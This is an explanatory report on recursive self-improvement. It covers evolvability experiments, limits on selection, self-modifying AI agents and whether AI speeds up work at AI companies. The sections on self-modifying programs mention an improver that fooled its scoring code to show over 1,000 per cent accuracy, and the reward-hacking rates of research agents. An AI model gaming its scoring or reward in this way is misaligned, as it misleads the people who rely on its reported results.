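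This comparison of apes and toddlers calls for caution for two reasons. In the social tasks, humans gave the demonstrations and gestures, so the apes had to understand another species. The physical tasks may also be poor at detecting differences in reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons. These monkeys have much smaller brains than apes, but their results were largely comparable. If the test barely separates monkeys from apes, a tie between apes and toddlers is weak evidence that they reason equally well.

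In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups of young children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could build up a solution over several steps. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes the puzzle box they used, which gave better rewards for longer sequences of actions. The more advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or monkeys. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* adds that the children often taught and imitated each other and shared what they won, which the other animals did not do.

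More recent experiments make the contrast less sharp. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues left a puzzle box with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, for three months. None of them worked out how to use it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. In the same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees never opened a two-step box by themselves, but about a third of the untrained bees learned to open it from trained ones.

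In both experiments, however, people supplied the invention. The demonstrator bees learned the first step only after the experimenters added a temporary reward for it. Chimpanzees can also be slow to replace a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers trained chimpanzees to get food from a box in a laborious way, then let them watch another chimpanzee use a faster one. Only a small minority switched at first, and most did so only after the researchers made the old method much less efficient.

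Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees for more than 30 years, argued that they built up their techniques for cracking nuts and collecting honey over generations. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* considers this plausible but points out that researchers infer it from differences between groups, since nobody saw it happen.

These experiments moderately support the view that culture explains much of the human rise, which is the basis of Pope's argument. They fit Byrnes's version better than Pope's, because in Byrnes's version sharing knowledge is only part of the process. Chimpanzees and even bees can pass on a skill they could not have invented, but they rarely invent such skills or give up a familiar method for a better one.

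### How much selection can add in a generation

Natural selection adds information to a genome when some individuals leave more offspring than others. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, of whom two survive to breed. One child in eight survives, which is three bits of selection, because 2^3 is 8. If they have four children and two survive, that is one bit.

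The physicist David MacKay modelled this process in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good positions. The population doubles in every generation, and the fitter half survives. The result depends on how the survivors reproduce:

- **Without sex**, each child is a copy of one parent with a few mutations. Selection soon uses up the differences between individuals and has to wait for mutation to create new ones. The population gains at most about one bit per generation.
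- **With sex**, each child receives a mixture of two parents' genes, which keeps producing individuals with unusually many good positions. Fitness then varies by an amount proportional to √G, and removing the lower half of the population raises the average by a similar amount.

For example, if G is 100 million and half the positions are good, the standard deviation of fitness is √G/2, or 5,000. The fitter half of the population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so one round of selection adds about 4,000 good positions.

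Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects this result because it assumes that the effects of genes add up. Many parts have to work together in a protein or an eye, so he thinks fitness is more like a product, in which one failure can ruin the whole. Worden measures information by how far selection has narrowed the range of observable traits in a species, and derives a limit of around one bit per generation, with or without sexual reproduction. In his example, a new trait needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. If each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, the species gains only 0.03 bits per generation.

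Worden's example assumes that the stages follow one another, but a sexual population can improve many traits at once. MacKay's result can also hold if fitness effects multiply rather than add. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so if every gene has a small effect, mostly the same individuals survive in both cases. Worden's objection is stronger for changes that are useless until several others are in place, which may often be the case in complex organs.

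*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general limit. The information gained per generation cannot exceed the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies within the population, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. Selection comes near this limit only when it acts weakly on many parts of the genome at once. Strong selection on a single gene can be less efficient by a factor of up to the population size.

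They give an example with an effective population of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness, in which the limit is about 600 bits per generation. They doubt that human ancestors gained information this fast, because some selection was probably strong and its direction may have changed. Still, the example shows how uncertain the limit is. Two million years is about 100,000 human generations, so selection could have added 100,000 bits (about 12 kilobytes) at one bit per generation, or 60 million bits at 600 per generation.

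Worden uses the lower limit to argue that humans share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates and mostly have more of the same circuits. This would support Yudkowsky's argument that only a few genetic changes can separate human brains from those of chimpanzees. But the higher limit allows a great deal of redesign, so the mathematics adds little to what the neuron counts suggest.

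The higher limit would also lower Pope's estimate that culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. If each of his brain updates stores one bit and selection adds 600 bits per generation, culture is only about 200 times faster, which would still be enough for his argument.

### Bacteria that became better at evolving

Yudkowsky and most of his critics treat natural selection as a process that improves organisms but hardly changes itself. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tested whether selection can make a lineage more likely to produce useful mutations.

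They used bacteria that can live in two forms. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of a liquid, and the other makes no cellulose. The team kept four populations of eight lineages each and repeated the following steps over a three-year experiment:

1. They grew each lineage in one form for several days, under conditions that favoured mutants of the other form.
2. They started the next round from a single mutant of the new form, so that the lineage had to evolve back again.
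3. If a lineage had produced no such mutant, they counted it as extinct and replaced it with a copy of one that had succeeded.

One population died out. Two others lost the use of a gene for repairing DNA, and mutations became at least 300 times as common across their whole genomes. In the fourth, a sequence of seven DNA letters in one gene began to gain and lose extra copies when the cell copied its DNA. One extra copy disabled the gene and switched cellulose production on, and losing that copy switched it off again. These mutations became about 10,000 times as common, with no increase in the general mutation rate. The share of lineages that died out in each round fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

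Earlier mutations had made the cells read this gene more often, and each had spread because it produced the form the bacteria needed at the time. More frequent reading also made copying errors in the gene more likely. Lineages prone to these errors then survived more often because they could switch form more reliably, so no foresight was necessary.

This process included a small feedback loop. Each extra copy of the sequence made further copying errors more likely, so the mutation rate could in principle have kept accelerating. But it rose only as far as selection favored. In the main experiment, the bacteria had enough time to acquire the right mutation without an extreme mutation rate, and every lineage that gained copies periodically went back to one copy. When the team used smaller populations and required a switch every 24 hours, the surviving lineages ended up with eight extra copies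 on average, and some had as many as 16.

Lineages that switched early also had more time to adapt in other ways. When cellulose-making bacteria switched through the repeated sequence, 21 per cent of the new mutants carried an additional mutation, compared with 6 per cent of those that switched by other routes. Tests on a sample of these mutations showed that some helped the bacteria grow.

Similar sequences help disease-causing bacteria escape their hosts' immune systems, so this kind of evolvability also exists outside the laboratory. Cruder changes to the mutation rate are common too. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that 6 of 12 populations of gut bacteria evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than their ancestor's, although most of these lineages later evolved lower rates.

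The experiment therefore refutes the claim that selection never changes the improver, but the change was narrow. The bacteria became much better at moving between two forms that their ancestors had already taken many times. A larger or better brain is a new form, so a lineage cannot get better at reaching it through repetition. Barnett and colleagues call their selection regime "contrived" and expect such strict conditions to be uncommon in nature, though they think competition between lineages matters more than biologists generally assume.

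There is no comparable evidence that mutations affecting the brain became more likely to be useful in hominins. Hominin generations lasted about 20 years instead of less than a day, and there were few separate lineages to compete. Baum's suggestion that evolution has become better at evolving now has a clear experimental example, which makes Yudkowsky's assumption that the search does not change less secure. But that example does little to reduce the contrast with AI research, where a system could change its methods for problems that are new to it.

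## Experiments with programs that modify themselves

The bacteria in Barnett's experiment became better at evolving, but only at switching between two forms that their ancestors had already taken. In principle, a program that can rewrite its own code has no such restriction. Since 2023, researchers have built several such programs, most of which use a language model to write the changes. What each experiment shows about recursive self-improvement depends on which parts the program could change, how the researchers tested the changes, how many rounds they ran and whether later rounds became easier.

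### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several improved versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, the team could run it on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a test problem.

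The test problem used strings of ten zeros and ones. A hidden rule labels each string by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. When GPT-4 wrote the changes, average scores over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement.

The revised improvers were also useful on other problems. The team tested one that had been through four rounds on five new tasks, without changing it further. On a standard logic problem it reached 75 per cent, while the original improver reached 21. The smallest gain was from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent, on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

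With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average scores fell over successive rounds. Only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3 per cent. Some of GPT-3.5's changes did little harm to the short solutions the team tested them on but damaged the improver's longer code, which then had to carry out the next round. This resembles the threshold that von Neumann described, below which machines can build only worse machines. A few rounds with GPT-4 cannot show whether it was far enough above such a threshold to keep improving the code.

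The scoring was also easy to fool. In an early version of the experiment, a revised program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent.

GPT-4 itself never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues do not call their system full recursive self-improvement. They also point out that an improver can get better at the test problem without getting better at improving itself.

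### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that a change helps before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests on programming tasks. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold for running commands and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

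1. It selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model reads the records of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. Children that do well go on to larger sets of up to 200.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

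Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but each working child an agent already has reduces its chances. For example, an agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four working children is slightly less likely to become a parent than one that solves 30 per cent and has none. The search therefore keeps returning to agents it has hardly explored.

The team ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The agents learned to view and replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a language model choose the best attempt.

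Comparison runs show how much the different parts of the system contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 per cent | 14.0 per cent |
| Full system | 50.0 per cent | 38.0 per cent |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0 per cent | 28.0 per cent |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 per cent | 14.0 per cent |
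| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7 per cent | 30.0 per cent |

About 60 per cent of the gain on each benchmark came from an unchanged agent editing others, without self-modification. The rest came from letting the improved agents do the editing. The archive mattered even more, because without it every later agent inherited the effects of a bad change. On SWE-bench, two of the changes that led to the final agent lowered the score at first, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

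Some evidence also suggests that the revised agents were better at editing. In the full system, 51 per cent of the children could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the starting agent made every change. But the figure was also 33 per cent in the version without an archive, where agents did modify themselves, so the choice of parents must explain part of the difference.

One run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, more than twice the cost of each comparison run (about $10,000). The full system's better agents also tended to cost more per task. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the cheaper Polyglot benchmark and got similar results, averaging 40.7 per cent over three runs.

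The headline scores probably overstate the improvement somewhat. The system chose its best agent by how it scored on a sample of tasks, which favours agents that were lucky on that sample. The agent it chose on Polyglot scored 38.0 per cent on the sample but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, where the starting agent scored 14.2 per cent.

The gains also carried over unevenly to other models. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The scaffold from the Polyglot run, which the system developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, improved two Claude models' scores on that benchmark by little more than one percentage point. Some of the changes in that scaffold may have made up for weaknesses that only o3-mini had.

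SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it checked rejected correct solutions. These flaws affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between versions, because all the versions used the same language model.

That model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, did not change. The rules for choosing parents and storing children also stayed the same, and so did the procedure that turned failures into instructions.

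### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Other systems use language models to evolve programs but don't try to improve the search itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the approach to a 2023 system, Evolution through Large Models, which used language models as "intelligent mutation operators". An ordinary evolutionary program changes its candidates at random, but a language model can write a new version that has some chance of working.

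Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for more changes. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on part of the software that trains Gemini. The company reported that it found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

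Gemini helped make later Gemini models cheaper to train, which is a real feedback loop but a weak one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced training time 700-fold in seven years, which is about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a saving of 1 per cent takes about four days. The saving also makes the next model a better improver only if Google uses it to make that model more capable. Liu and colleagues class AlphaEvolve as a system that improves its outputs, and do not list the improver among the things it changes.

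### Successors that can edit the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decided what an agent should change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes, and it can rewrite both. The language models and the tests stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parent agents in the main experiments.

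The extra freedom brought no clear advantage in programming. Hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They did much better than the Darwin Gödel Machine at predicting whether AI conferences had accepted a paper, a task for which the older system's instructions were unsuitable. Their median accuracy was 71 per cent after 100 rounds. The older system reached 59 per cent once people had rewritten its instructions for the task, and the difference was then not statistically significant. Hyperagents had therefore done roughly the work that a human engineer would otherwise have had to do.

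The most informative test isolated the improver. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had developed while working on paper review and on the training of simulated robots, and stopped them from changing further. The researchers then had these improvers build agents for a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Over 50 rounds, the original improver typically made no progress, while the revised ones made large gains. The revised improvers had added features useful for almost any task, such as a memory of earlier attempts and a record of which changes had worked.

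This is direct evidence that self-modification produced a better improver. But the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain may have come from fixing that. The team also says its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score. In its system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. Each new version of the inner agent gets the same budget for each task, including the cost of running its experiments, so it cannot score higher just by spending more. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new version beats the best score so far on data that the inner agent never sees.

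In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. On four benchmarks not used in the run, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' version, although an earlier agent from the same run beat the final one on two of them.

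The rewrites also reduced reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent. The system had not selected for this directly, but grading on hidden data favours agents whose solutions work.

Despite the paper's title, the improver in this run, the outer agent, stayed as the engineers had built it. It never adopted any of the improvements it found for the inner agent.

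### Training on a model's own output

Scaffold changes do not alter a model's weights, but a model can also write training material that is then used to update them. The results depend heavily on whether something outside the model checks that material.

Liu and colleagues describe several methods that include such a check. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, and the next round of training uses only the attempts that reached the correct answer. In Absolute Zero, the model also invents the problems, and a computer runs code to verify them.

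Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, tried this kind of training on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The model diagnosed its own failures and wrote the training examples without help from a stronger model, and automatic tests decided whether each attempt had succeeded. Updating the weights raised the model's average score on four programming, science and mathematics benchmarks by 3.9 percentage points. Changing the scaffold raised it by 6.6 points on the same budget, and a system that could choose among updating the weights, changing the scaffold and creating new data raised it by 10.9.

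*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews evidence that improvement tends to stop or reverse without an outside check. When a model revises its own answers using *Self-Refine*, gains level off after a few rounds. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models often got worse when they tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

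Training can make such losses permanent. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a very small share of generated data can cause collapse, after which a larger training set no longer helps.

Part of the explanation is statistical. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a rare fact, and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If it writes a thousand texts for its successor, there is a 37 per cent chance that none mentions the fact. The successor then has nothing to learn it from, and neither do the models after it. Small animal populations lose rare genes by chance in much the same way, although mutation can sometimes restore them.

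Another explanation is that a model's evaluations have the same weaknesses as its answers. If the model gives a wrong answer because of an error in what it has learned about a topic, it will probably rate that answer as correct. Training on the answer then reinforces the error.

Tan and colleagues compare a system that learns only from itself to an amplifier, which can strengthen a model's existing abilities but cannot add knowledge. Zenil and colleagues reach the same limit using information theory. An outside test that returns only pass or fail provides at most one bit of information per attempt. That can still be very useful if the model sometimes finds the right method and needs to learn to use it every time, but it will not help with a fact that the model has never been given and cannot work out.

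### Between evolution and design

These systems keep the variation and selection of biological evolution, but a language model with some idea of what might help proposes the variants.

In the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment, GPT-4 often suggested that the improver use an evolutionary algorithm. Many of the algorithms it wrote changed characters or lines of code at random, which the researchers thought extremely unlikely to work. The more reasonable ones asked a language model to write the mutations. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a language model to write its changes, and it improved substantially in only 80 rounds.

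It was still poor at predicting which changes would help. About half of its children could no longer edit code, and 92 of the 99 rewrites by the outer agent in AIDE² failed or fell short of the best version so far. Both systems depended on selection to find the few changes that helped. Evolution and design are therefore better seen as two ends of a scale, as Boudry and Friederich's comparison suggests. Systems that use language models lie between blind mutation at one end and the original Gödel machine at the other, and they should move towards design as the models get better at predicting which changes will work.

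Some researchers have also borrowed the idea of selecting for evolvability. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The best current agent may have poor descendants, and a mediocre one may lead to something much better. Liu and colleagues report that experiments with this system found such differences. Selection worked similarly in Barnett's bacteria.

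These experiments still differ from biological evolution in important ways. The language model that writes the mutations does not evolve during these runs, whereas selection in bacteria can change how mutations arise. The model also learned most of what it knows about programming from people. The experimenters choose the goal and provide the machinery for copying and testing, while an organism has to survive and reproduce for itself. Evolution cannot return to an extinct species, but the archive preserves working ancestors indefinitely, so a search can return to an agent from 50 rounds earlier.

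The experiments support the view that foresight can replace a large number of trials, one of the points on which Baum and Yudkowsky disagreed. But that foresight came mostly from human knowledge of how to build software. The experiments provide much less evidence about how many trials a system would need once it had used up what people already know.

### Whether later rounds become easier

In the main AIDE² run, improvements did not become easier to find. The first two accepted rewrites took six proposals, and the last two took 38. The outer agent stayed the same throughout, so this mainly shows how quickly a fixed improver used up the easy changes.

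Srikanth and colleagues also tried using one of the agents discovered during the run as the outer agent, and it continued to find improvements. Liu and colleagues report that the team compared it with the original outer agent in three runs of 50 steps each, starting from the same inner agent. The two sets of runs ended with grades of about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show a difference. More runs might have revealed one but would have been very expensive.

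The strongest evidence for a better improver comes from Tan and colleagues. Their system works in terms, each of which is a complete cycle of changes with a fixed budget. After the first term, they continued from the same improved Qwen model in two ways. One copy kept the original improver, while the other used an improver that the system revised after each term. Average scores rose as follows, in percentage points:

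| Term | Original improver | Revised improver |
|---|---|---|
| 1, shared by both | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The second term gives the cleanest comparison, because both improvers started from the same model with the same budget. The revised improver gained almost 50% more than the other. That budget excluded the cost of revising it, so the advantage would be smaller if that money had gone into ordinary improvements instead.

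The gains still shrank quickly on both paths. Even the better copy still failed about a third of the benchmark tasks after five terms, so a shortage of difficult tasks does not explain the slowdown. Revising the improver delayed the slowdown by about one term.

Six of the strongest models available in 2026 followed the same pattern when they revised only their scaffolds. On a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, their average score rose by 7.3 points in the first term, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. They started at 80 per cent, so they had less room to improve, but the share of remaining failures they eliminated also fell, from 37 per cent in the first term to 22 in the second and 12 in the third.

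None of these experiments has met Sunehag's standard for recursive self-improvement over several rounds, because none has shown successors getting increasing improvement from the same effort. This may be because the experiments left so much fixed. Most of the systems could not change their model's weights, and even Tan's made only limited updates to an existing model. A company that trains a new model between rounds gives the improver new abilities that no scaffold could provide, but a round then takes months and costs far more.

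Most of the evidence also comes from tasks that a computer can mark. In a survey of 45 self-improving systems, Tan and colleagues found that 69 per cent relied on tests, answer keys or similar automatic checks. Salvaggio's doubt whether such progress extends to the rest of research therefore applies here too.

Programs can improve themselves by rewriting their own code, and the improvements often carry over to new tasks. Hyperagents and Tan's system have produced better improvers than the ones they started with. In the longest controlled comparison so far, a better improver produced larger gains, but the gains still shrank over the five terms.

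## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Most experimental systems that rewrite themselves use the same language model throughout. AI companies train new models every few months and use each one to help build the next, so any compounding should appear at these companies first. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its work its models do, and let an outside group examine its internal records. Claude now does far more of the company's work than it did a year ago, and Anthropic's models are probably improving faster. It is much less clear that progress would keep speeding up without more staff and chips.

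### How much of the work AI does

Claude completes much more of Anthropic's work without help than it used to. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. A session counted as a success only if Claude clearly finished the task without needing correction. Another Claude model judged the sessions, so the figures could be too high, and they can also change when staff give Claude different tasks.

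Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the gain is still large. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher can get done. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, research as a whole would speed up by less, because it also depends on experiments.

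In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what a fourfold gain would mean. On one reading, AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely.

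There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. A controlled trial by METR in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 per cent slower. METR started another in August 2025 with newer tools, but METR (2026) now considers that trial's data unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understates the benefit.

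Anthropic's tests of Claude avoid the problem of self-reporting. In one, the model has to speed up the training of a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is strong evidence that Claude can improve a program when someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure success.

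In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents more freedom and had them investigate how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

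Claude's main weakness is still choosing what to work on, though it is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen the wrong next step, and asked different models what they would do instead. A Claude model that could see how each session ended then compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model from November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and those of Mythos Preview in 64 per cent. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test shows that the models have improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than its users.

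Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to set research directions well, the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each person can direct much more work. This conclusion does not follow. If people must do 5 per cent of the work at their old speed, automating the rest makes research at most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous gain, but better models could not raise the limit unless they also reduced the share of the work that people do.

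### What public discoveries show

If AI had become much better at finding algorithms, the public record might show it. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the rate of discovery around January 2026. They found that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too, although it is hard to measure. By August, AI had helped solve three problems that year from well-known lists of open questions, which they consider weak evidence of acceleration.

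Cunningham and Rush examined seven records of algorithmic progress and found no clear acceleration in any of them. One was a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI made five of the contributions, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and none of those gains came from AI.

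This matters because recursive self-improvement depends on finding better algorithms. Companies, however, have strong reasons to keep their best algorithms secret. OpenAI did disclose that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had launched and monitored the training of a component that made text generation over 15 per cent more efficient. Outside researchers may also get less help from AI than company staff do, since Anthropic limits what its Fable 5 model will do for people developing leading language models. The public record counts against a general acceleration in algorithmic progress, but for these reasons it is weaker evidence about what happens inside the companies.

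### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

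METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. It compared growth in the index since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
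| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other developers tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their scores the misleading ones. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

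Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors also mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

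Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, but it had to let METR say when it did so. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

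Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Around then, companies began training models to reason through problems step by step, and AI was doing little of the research. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the acceleration it found is in addition to the one Epoch AI reports.

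Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said in a public document that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

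The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, if the doubling is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. On a related question, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

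### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. For example, if each had contributed half of the old pace, the factor would be 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.
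2. Finding better algorithms requires labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the supply of compute for experiments stays on its old path, progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary gain is higher, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic staff have informally reported gains of about twelvefold from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. Such reports are unreliable, so the agreement is weak support. The calculation also depends on the assumption about experiments, because a company that greatly expanded its research compute would need a much smaller gain in labour.

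### How much of the acceleration came from research compute

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic probably did expand its research compute. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to provide more compute to test them. Research compute is separate from final training compute, which METR ruled out as the cause of the acceleration.

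Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress in software depends on both inputs:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes research labour twice as productive and compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, for a total of exactly 2. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of this effect and compute for 45. METR attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and dividing that 80 per cent in the same proportions gives 44 per cent for AI and 36 for compute. The other 20 per cent comes from other causes.

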